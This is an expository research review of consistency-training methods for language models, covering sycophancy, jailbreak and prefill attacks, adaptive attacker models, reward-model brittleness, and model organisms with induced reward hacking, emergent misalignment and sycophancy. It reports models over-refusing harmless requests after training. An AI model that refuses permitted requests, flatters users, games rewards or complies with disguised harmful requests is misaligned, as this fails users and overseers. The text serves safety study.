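| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
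| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

On the Gemma models, BCT and ACT both raised scores on the sycophancy test by roughly 10 to 15 points, with little or no loss of accuracy. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was much less sycophantic before training, BCT raised the score by three points and ACT by less than one. Newer and stronger models may have even less to gain on this test.

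ACT also fell well short of what patching had suggested was possible. After ACT, Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggestion 64% of the time, about as often as when the researchers patched a single layer. A model that avoids the suggestion can still pick another wrong option.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) and activation consistency training (ACT) seem to work differently inside the model. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, the distance between its activations on clean and wrapped prompts rose. Training with ACT hardly reduced the BCT loss.

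### Jailbreaks and harmless requests

When a jailbreak disguises a harmful request, the right response is the refusal the model gives to the direct request. Irpan and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in several kinds of misleading framing and kept only the pairs in which the model refused the direct prompt but complied with the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model.

The filter selects pairs by disagreement and prevents unsafe clean responses from becoming targets. It brings the method closer to adversarial training, because every wrapped prompt in the set has made the model fail at least once. But the filter tests only the original model, whereas full adversarial training would keep looking for new prompts that make the model fail as it changes.

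They measured the share of attacks that succeeded on two collections of harmful requests, ClearHarm and WildguardTest. To check for excessive refusals, they also used harmless requests that look harmful, from XSTest and WildJailbreak. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

| Training | ClearHarm attacks that succeed | WildguardTest attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
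|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Old responses | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT stopped nearly all attacks but also made the model refuse about a quarter of harmless WildJailbreak requests. ACT stopped far fewer attacks and had less effect on harmless requests. Combining the two gave about the same result as BCT alone. On the Gemma models, BCT reduced the success rate of ClearHarm attacks to between 2% and 34%, with smaller losses on harmless requests.

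The harmless sets contain only 86 and 105 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. These prompts are also much harder to distinguish from harmful ones than ordinary requests are. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in examples of harmless requests with helpful answers would reduce excessive refusals, but they didn't test this. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash judged all the responses. On deliberately difficult cases, the researchers agreed with it 91% of the time about harmful compliance but only 79% about refusals of harmless requests.

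### Old responses as training data

Developers often train models on existing responses written by people or earlier models. Irpan and colleagues describe two ways such data go stale. The rules for what the model should say may have changed since the responses were written, so training enforces an outdated policy. The responses may also come from a weaker model, and training on them can make a stronger model less capable. BCT and ACT avoid both problems by using the model being trained to generate the targets.

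The clearest case of harm from a weaker model's responses is in the sycophancy table. Fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo cut its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4% and made it more sycophantic.

The jailbreak results are less clear, perhaps because the old responses there came from the immediately preceding generation. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on old responses left more attacks successful than BCT did but preserved more answers to harmless WildJailbreak requests (87.5% compared with 73.1%). On Gemma 3 27B, BCT preserved more of these answers (89.4% compared with 69.9%). MMLU accuracy after jailbreak training was 0.5 to 1.6 points lower with old responses on all three models tested. Responses from a very old model are evidently harmful, but those from a recent one may do little damage. Nobody tested the effect of outdated rules directly. The argument for fresh data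 there is that a model already following the new rules will produce targets that follow them too.

### Training on what the model actually writes

BCT generates its targets once, before training. The model therefore practises continuing good responses, but never practises recovering when it has begun a bad one. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model in training write its own responses and score them:

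1. The current model, the student, writes a response to the wrapped prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the clean prompt and computes the probability that it would have given to each token of that response.
3. Training lowers the probability of tokens that the student found much more likely than the teacher did, and raises it in the opposite case.

The score for a token *y*ₜ is

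$$\delta_t=\log p_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid \text{wrapped},\,y_{<t})-\log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid \text{clean},\,y_{<t})$$

where *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> stands for the tokens before it. In the 2+2 example, the student answers A with a probability of 60%, whereas the teacher would do so with 5%, so δ = ln(0.60/0.05) ≈ 2.48 and training pushes A down. For B, δ = ln(0.40/0.95) ≈ −0.87, so training pushes B up. The average over the student's answers, 0.6 × 2.48 − 0.4 × 0.87 ≈ 1.14, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the wrapped prediction first. TRADES and virtual adversarial training put the clean prediction first. The order used here gives most weight to mistakes that the student really makes.

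Han and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy with 2,000 MMLU questions that weren't in the training data. These figures show how often each model gave the user's wrong answer, with the part caused by the suggestion in brackets:

| Model | Before | BCT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5% (10.3) | 12.9% (6.6) | 8.6% (2.5) |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8% (13.3) | 12.0% (6.6) | 8.9% (3.5) |
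| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9% (5.6) | 8.7% (3.3) | 6.7% (1.2) |

On-policy training removed about three quarters or more of the suggestion's effect. The rest of each total, between 5.3 and 6.3 points, hardly changed. It consists of wrong answers that the models also give without the suggestion, so a consistency loss does not penalise them.

The comparison with BCT isn't quite even, because the on-policy method trained on four responses per prompt and BCT on one. Each on-policy step also uses more compute, since the student must generate new responses and the teacher must score them.

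The same procedure can work in reverse, with extra information in the teacher's prompt. Han and colleagues gave the teacher a relevant safety fact, for example that small children shouldn't eat whole cherry tomatoes, and trained the student to respond as if it had been told the fact too. In areas that the training didn't cover, models trained this way mentioned relevant dangers more often in two of three cases than models fine-tuned on fixed responses, and equally often in the third.

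### Other places to measure disagreement

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, applied consistency losses to two more parts of the network. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on every earlier token. Their AttCT method penalises differences between these weights in the clean and wrapped prompts, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that always stays finite. MLPCT compares the hidden units of the layers between the attention steps. If these are *h* in the clean prompt and *h̃* in the wrapped one, the loss for a token at one layer is

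$$1-\frac{\tilde h\cdot h}{\lVert\tilde h\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}$$

which is zero when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

On multiple-choice sycophancy tests with five models, AttCT reduced the effect to 2% of its original size and MLPCT to 19%, both much better than BCT. No method did much to reduce sycophancy on a different benchmark. On jailbreaks, AttCT did best, but the margin was too small to be conclusive.

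The paper's most useful finding is that internal matching can't work against prefill attacks, in which somebody supplies the first words of the model's response. Those words come after the prompt, and a token's activations can't depend on later tokens, so the activations and attention weights throughout the prompt are the same with and without the attack. A loss that compares them is zero from the start, and training on it doesn't change the model. BCT compares predictions after the supplied words, and it reduced the effect of the attack to 0%.

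BCT also did best when the unwanted behaviour developed over a long text. In one test, the prompt listed individually harmless biographical facts about a notorious person, which led the model to answer as that person 93% of the time before BCT. After BCT with facts about only one person, it did not do this for any of 44 people. MLPCT prevented the behaviour equally well, but it made the model's answers worse when the facts described harmless people.

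In another test, a user rejected the model's work up to 20 times in a row. Gemma models without consistency training responded with text that reads as distressed. BCT nearly eliminated such text, while the losses on internal activations made it more common.

Training against one problem sometimes helped with another. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT on jailbreaks cut sycophancy by 58%. But BCT on repeated rejection raised the share of successful ClearHarm attacks from 49% to 87%. The target responses for repeated rejection stay calm and keep helping, which is wrong when the request is harmful.

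The same experiments raise some doubt about whether BCT works reliably against jailbreaks. After BCT on jailbreaks, Gemma 3 27B's ClearHarm rate was 51%, no better than the 49% before training, whereas Irpan and colleagues had cut it from 76.4% to 11.0% on the same model. The two groups used different attacks and fine-tuning methods, so the benefit must depend heavily on such choices.

### When the user is right

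If the user knows more than the model, agreeing with the user's suggestion improves the answer, so the clean and wrapped prompts aren't equivalent. Chua and colleagues chose the suggested answers at random, partly so that the model wouldn't learn to treat suggestions as wrong. But their tests, like those of Irpan and colleagues, used only wrong suggestions.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested both kinds in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,213 questions with BCT, ACT, AttCT and a fourth method, RMCT, which uses reinforcement learning to make the model give the suggested answer about as often with the suggestion as without it. The suggestion was right in about a fifth of the training questions.

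They then took questions that the models got wrong without help. Before training, the models followed a suggestion on more than half of these, whether it was right or wrong. After training, they followed both kinds far less often. The rate for right suggestions fell about as much as the rate for wrong ones, from 2 points less to 7 points more depending on the method. Making the BCT targets depend on whether the suggestion was right mostly just weakened the training's effect.

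A model that ignores every suggestion minimises all of these losses. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use. An exam marker's assistant should probably ignore the candidate's confidence, but a doctor who tells a model her suspected diagnosis may be giving it evidence.

The suggestion's position also mattered. In training, every suggestion came before the question. When the suggestion came at the very end of the prompt instead, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of its effect, and BCT made Llama slightly worse than before training. RMCT on Llama held up best. Chua and colleagues had varied the suggestion's position during training, which changes where in the prompt the training works.

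RMCT made Gemma much more resistant to unfamiliar cues, but this apparent success illustrates the old problem of constant answers. The trained model answered "D" to 54% of questions even without a suggestion, and a model biased towards D will often resist a suggestion of A, B or C.

Gupta and colleagues also looked at a small group of attention heads, the units that compute attention weights, which were already known to carry suggestions to the answer. Resetting these heads to their clean-prompt values after training corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that suggestions still caused, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. So the training had weakened the route from suggestion to answer but hadn't removed it.

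### Reward models and paraphrases

Reward models are also sensitive to wording. They score a language model's responses so that developers can train it to produce better ones, and they learn from people's choices between pairs of responses. *reWordBench* (2025) tests whether their scores stay reliable under changes that preserve the meaning of a text or the correct ranking of two responses. All the leading reward models on an established benchmark proved brittle under such changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) ran the test on further models and describes large drops in accuracy after minor edits, including edits specific to code, mathematics and safety prompts.

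Suppose a reward model scores a good response 2.0 and a worse one 1.5, but scores a paraphrase of the good response only 1.2. The ranking then depends on the wording, and a language model trained on these scores may learn the favoured phrasing instead of better content. reWordBench trains the reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. The simplest penalty is the squared difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase, here 0.8² = 0.64. Giving every response the same score would also reduce this penalty to zero, but the ordinary loss on people's choices between responses prevents that, as the loss on labelled images did in semi-supervised learning.

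This made the reward models more consistent on the benchmark, and language models trained with them gave better responses. But other language models judged those responses, and people might have ranked them differently. Models also wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked only a few by hand. If a paraphrase drops a "not", the penalty trains the reward model to ignore the change in meaning.

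### Attackers that adapt

A real attacker can rewrite a failed prompt and try again. Chua et al., Irpan et al., Gautam et al. and Gupta et al. tested their models on fixed sets of prompts, and reWordBench uses a fixed list of transformations. Some of these tests include kinds of prompt absent from training, but none includes an attacker who revises prompts in response to the defence. Han et al. did use an adaptive attacker, but only for jailbreaks.

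They trained a separate language model with 7 billion parameters to attack each defended model, rewarding it when the target complied with a harmful request. The attacker could see the target's replies and revise its prompt. For each of 83 requests that it hadn't trained on, it had eight sessions of up to five attempts, and a single success counted. The table shows the share of requests for which an attack succeeded:

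| Model | Attack | No training | BCT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Fixed | 31.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Adaptive | 95% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fixed | 37.8% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Adaptive | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Fixed | 36.2% | 0% | 1.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Adaptive | 94% | 0% | 0% |

On Qwen3-4B, BCT stopped almost all of the fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on one request in six. The paper's abstract gives BCT an average success rate of 87% in defending against the adaptive attacker, while the detailed results in the table average 90%. With on-policy training, the attacker succeeded on none of 83 requests, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 4.4%. A stronger attacker, or a patient person, might also find prompts that the small attacker model missed.

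BCT's perfect score on gpt-oss-20b is misleading, because the training had largely ruined the model. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 90.6% to 6.8%. On-policy training left that accuracy at 88.4%, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the same problems from 80.8% to 59.2%, only slightly above the 57.4% after BCT.

BCT may not have caused all of the damage. Han and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high for BCT as for the on-policy method, and they apparently trained the BCT models on the jailbreak pairs alone, without the ordinary instructions that made up half of the samples in the original recipe. A lower learning rate and some ordinary instructions might have preserved more of the models' abilities, but BCT might then also have stopped fewer attacks.

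## 2022–2026: errors on which a model is consistent

If a model gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question, a method that only checks for differences between its answers cannot detect the mistake. Most of the errors that remained after Han and colleagues' on-policy training were of this kind.

However, a false answer may contradict another statement that the model classifies as true. Since 2022, researchers have tried to use such contradictions to separate true answers from false ones without labels.

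### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a model's knowledge in its activations instead of its answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search or CCS, uses the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations:

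1. Turn each question into two statements, one that answers it "Yes" and one that answers it "No".
2. Run the model on both and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word was used.
4. Train the probe to give each statement a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", by minimising

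$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is a consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always output 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term penalises low confidence. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.05.

A probe that gets every answer backwards can also reach zero loss, so someone still has to determine which direction means "true". Co-training had the same ambiguity. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy the loss.

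Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features satisfy it too. Let *h*(*q*) be any yes-or-no property of the question *q*, such as whether it mentions a company, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Now take a probe with

$$p^+=h(q),\qquad p^-=1-h(q)$$

The two probabilities always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero on every question. The probe's "answer" is whether the question mentions a company. Subtracting the averages in step 3 doesn't rule this out, because it removes what all "Yes" statements have in common but not a difference between "Yes" and "No" that reverses depending on *h*.

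The proof shows that the loss permits such probes, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A co-author's talk, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, describes a test of this in which the researchers added a character called Alice to a set of classification questions. Alice is an anti-capitalist who always answers wrongly about companies and correctly about everything else. About half of the probes learned the feature corresponding to Alice instead of the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the general problem that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

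### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a stronger requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels that a pre-trained language model can predict from one another. For a set *D* of inputs *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, it maximises

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big)-\text{number of contradictions}$$

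The sum is high when the labels follow a single concept that the model recognises. The last term counts pairs of labels that break a simple rule, for example that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be correct. Without this term, the search could give every input the same label, which would also make the labels easy to predict.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Accepting the claims in favour of honesty and correct code breaks no rule, and each label makes the other more predictable. Accepting the two opposite claims breaks no rule either, but the model assigns that labelling a lower probability because it has learned what "harmless" means. The CCS loss cannot distinguish between the two labellings.

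The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an input, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. The search keeps any change that raises *U*, and keeps a change that lowers *U* by Δ with probability *e*^(−Δ/*T*), where *T* falls as the search goes on. With the published settings, it keeps a change that lowers the score by 2 with probability 82% at the first step and about 21% after 1,000 steps. This gives it a chance to recover from poor initial labels. Ordinary fine-tuning then trains the model on the final labels.

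These are the test accuracies on four tasks:

| Task | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM | Supervised labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true? (common misconceptions) | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | – | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

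The supervised labels are the benchmarks' reference labels, except in the third row, where they come from one human annotator per example. ICM came within about a point of the reference labels and did better than the human labels. People labelled only about 60% of the blog posts correctly, so their labels would have been a poor substitute for the reference labels on that task.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with production-grade human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The scores came from another production reward model, so they don't measure what people would have preferred.

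ICM can only find concepts that already stand out to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. People therefore still have to check that the labels match what they want.

Another of their tests suggests that ICM's mistakes are systematic. The model did worse when they replaced ICM's labels with equally accurate ones whose mistakes were random. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. If so, the wrong labels fit it too, and training on them would reinforce errors that the model makes consistently.

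### The case for optimising consistency

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should optimise consistency directly and much more widely. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, and they point out that sycophancy and factual contradictions persist even though developers are close to using up the text that is easy to obtain. They propose a general score for a pair of inputs and the model's answers:

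$$\phi=\mathbb{1}\big[R(x_1,x_2)\Rightarrow S(y_1,y_2)\big]-1$$

If the inputs are related by *R*, the answers must be related by *S*. The score is 0 if they are and −1 if they aren't. For example, paraphrases must get answers that agree, and two contradictory statements must get contradictory verdicts.

The wider choice of relations can reveal errors that paraphrases miss. A model might name Sydney as the capital of Australia however the question is worded, yet say "yes" when asked whether the capital is Canberra. But the rule for contradictions is too strict as written. "Sydney is the capital" and "Melbourne is the capital" contradict each other, and a model that correctly rejects both would get a score of −1. ICM's rule, that two different answers can't both be true, avoids this problem.

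Consistency also doesn't determine which of two contradictory answers the model should give up. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan and must then reject statements that conflict with this. Japan has had several emperors since Meiji, so the consistency objective would spread the mistake to other answers.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect coherent answers to be good. A large model trained only to fit a limited set of labels can overfit them, so the paper adds a preference for answers that are jointly likely under the pre-trained model. It argues that pre-trained models give the tightest worst-case guarantee of any available starting point, because they were trained on the largest sample of data. But a misconception common in that data could be as coherent as the truth.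 The paper calls the whole training process semi-supervised, although the coherence step uses no labels.

### Consistency training on faulty models

All of this assumes a model whose most coherent answers are mostly good. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when they aren't. They fine-tuned open models to have a known fault, applied consistency training, and measured whether the fault shrank or grew. Researchers call such deliberately flawed models model organisms. Africa and Mani made 108 of them from seven models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, using four faults:

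- Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task. The models learned it from about 1,000 examples, such as code that only passes the listed tests.
- Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that follows narrow training. The models learned to give risky financial advice and then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, for example about what they would do as ruler of the world.
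- A spurious correlation is a misleading shortcut. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned "ambiance" were positive, and in the test data they weren't.
- Sycophancy came from about 20 problems on greatest common divisors, in which the model confirmed a user's correct answer. The models then confirmed wrong answers as well.

Africa and Mani compared seven methods. BCT and ACT match the model's predictions or activations on wrapped prompts to those on clean ones. In the other five, the faulty model writes pseudo-labels for new prompts and then trains on them:

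- Self-confidence keeps the response with the highest average probability per token out of three.
- Diverse decoding generates three responses by different procedures and keeps the one that a separate ranking model prefers.
- Multi-view consistency keeps a response only if it matches the model's answer in another format, such as step-by-step reasoning.
- Self-refinement has the model improve its own draft.
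- Self-rewarding has the model score its own response and adds the score to the training text.

The table shows how often each fault occurred before consistency training, and the average change in percentage points for models of up to 20 billion parameters. The last column includes all methods and a few runs with larger models:

| Fault | Rate before | Five pseudo-label methods | BCT | ACT | Runs in which it shrank |
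|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 | 63% |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 | 72% |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 | 25% |

(These results cover 682 runs. The text of the paper gives a total of 602, apparently because it counts only half of the BCT and ACT runs.)

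The methods usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but usually not sycophancy. The large reductions from BCT and ACT may partly reflect damage to the models, which may have left them unable to carry out a reward hack. After training, these models averaged only 26% and 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The other five methods averaged about 52%, or about 33% in another table in the same paper.

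The sycophancy result is narrower than it appears in the table. With the pseudo-label methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had only been pre-trained, but fell by 0.2 points in the version that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. If the five smaller models are weighted equally, the base Llama model accounts for nearly all of the average increase. The last column doesn't show how many runs got worse, because it counts every run in which the fault didn't shrink. That includes runs with no change, such as those where a model already agreed with every wrong answer and couldn't become more sycophantic.

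Irpan and colleagues had reduced sycophancy with the same two methods, BCT and ACT. Africa and Mani attribute the difference in results to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues trained ordinary models, whose clean answers were mostly sound, whereas a sycophantic model organism's clean answers often contain the fault. This explanation is incomplete, because the clean prompt in the paper's example only asks for a greatest common divisor and doesn't include an answer from the user to agree with. Damage to the models could be another cause, since a model that can't work out the right answer has no basis for correcting the user.

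### Why some faults shrink

Africa and Mani analyse methods that generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score. They prove that this selection makes misalignment more common if higher-scoring responses are more often misaligned, and less common if they are less often misaligned. In the first case, generating more candidates increases misalignment further.

Suppose half of all responses get a high score, and 40% of those are misaligned, compared with 20% of the rest. A random response is then misaligned 30% of the time. With three candidates, at least one has a high score seven times out of eight, so the selected response is misaligned ⅞ × 40% + ⅛ × 20% = 37.5% of the time. Swapping the two rates gives 22.5%.

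In the experiments, scores were mostly only weakly related to misalignment. The misalignment rate usually varied by less than 10 points between the lowest and highest scores. Training on a single unselected response reduced reward hacking about as well as training on one chosen from up to 16, so something other than selection must explain most of the effect. Africa and Mani think it is the change in the overall distribution of training responses.

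To test this, they trained each model on its own most probable responses, with no scoring or filtering. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy by 0.7. They suggest that selection or refinement contributes to the increase in sycophancy of 4 to 8 points under four of the five pseudo-label methods. But only multi-view consistency differed significantly from this control in direct comparisons, and some of the methods sampled responses more randomly than the control.

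Their broader hypothesis is that consistency training removes brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. Agreeing with the user is a simple strategy that works for any question, whereas a reward hack depends on the details of the task. To support this hypothesis, they compared how an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model responded to the same prompts. The two models' responses differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing two models, rather than one model's answers to altered prompts.

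A fault can also become more coherent as models grow. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking grew in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, while emergent misalignment shrank in all ten. Africa and Mani ran each combination of model and method only once, so they call these results exploratory.

They list further limits: they induced the faults artificially, language models judged many of the responses, and none of the model organisms was deceptive or scheming. They expect deception and scheming to be coherent faults. They recommend removing sycophancy and similar faults before consistency training, and testing for misalignment again afterwards at the scale at which the model will be used.

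### Auditing the answers that agree

Testing for consistent errors requires labels from outside the model, and disagreement doesn't show which examples to label. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 equivalent pairs, the model's answers differ on 1,000 pairs and agree on 9,000, and both answers are wrong on 4% of the pairs where they agree. If people label only the disagreements, they miss all 360 consistent errors.

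A random audit of 300 agreeing pairs should find about 12 of these errors, or one for every 25 labels. Labelling disagreements finds errors with fewer labels, because every disagreement contains at least one. The audit is mainly useful for estimating how many errors remain. With 12 errors in 300 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 2% to 7%, or roughly 200 to 620 errors among the 9,000. If the audit found none, there could still be up to about 90.

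The audit corrects only the 12 errors it finds, so about 348 remain. To find more of them, someone would have to look for a pattern in the 12, such as a shared topic, and search the pool for similar cases.

Annotators' mistakes matter more here than for disagreements. If annotators are wrong 5% of the time, they will reject about 14 of the 288 correct answers along with 11 of the 12 wrong ones. More than half of the apparent errors would then be correct answers, so each one needs a second opinion. For the blog posts, where people were right only 60% of the time, such an audit would be useless.

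Repeated audits could also reveal whether consistency training is turning disagreements into consistent errors. Suppose training removes 800 of the 1,000 disagreements, leaving the model consistently right on 500 of those pairs and consistently wrong on 300. Consistent errors rise from 360 to 660. With two possible answers, the average error rate still falls from 8.6% to 7.6%, so a developer who tracks only accuracy and disagreement would see an improvement. But labelling the remaining 200 disagreements would leave 660 errors, whereas labelling all 1,000 before training would have left 360.

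An audit of 300 pairs would find about 12 errors before this training and 20 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,200 pairs each time, the expected numbers are 48 and 81, which would make the change fairly clear.

### Deferring to stronger oversight

Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to AI safety uses active learning and judges that defer to stronger oversight. A judge is a model that evaluates another model's work, and it defers by passing a case to a more reliable but more expensive source, such as a person with more time or better tools.

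Deferral can catch some errors that a search for disagreement misses, because a judge may have low confidence in an answer that never changes. In the invented pool, suppose the judge has low confidence in 900 of the 9,000 agreeing pairs, and 15% of those are wrong. Deferring all 900 would find 135 of the 360 errors, using fewer than seven labels per error found. The other 225 errors are among the answers the judge accepts with high confidence. A judge from the same model family, or trained on similar data, may make the same mistakes, so random audits of the answers it accepts are still necessary.

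*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) is a small study that examined cases where models agreed as well as cases where they disagreed. Four language models sorted 1,260 public comments on a proposed US rule about shops that accept food benefits. Their average accuracy in telling support from opposition was between 93% and 96%, but the themes they identified differed a great deal. The researchers drew 40 comments evenly from four groups, including one in which all the models had chosen the same theme. A single annotator labelled the comments without seeing the models' labels, then saw those labels and revised their own. The revisions often introduced interpretations that none of the models had offered, so comparing the models with one another would not have revealed what was missing. The researchers did not train a model on the annotator's labels.

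The research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Africa and Mani work, lists related open questions. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* asks whether ICM can correct a model that is misaligned to begin with. In a weaker test, Wen and colleagues started the search with entirely wrong labels but used an ordinary model to correct them, and accuracy fell only moderately. The agenda also asks whether methods that pass probabilities between related statements could separate aligned solutions from equally coherent misaligned ones.

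Checking consistency across a very large set of problems is also an open question. A short question has obvious variants to compare, but a plan for an experiment could conflict with many other claims, and the model would have to find the relevant ones itself. AISI says that nobody knows whether consistency on subsets of a fixed size ensures consistency overall, and suggests that ideas from active learning and adversarial games may help.
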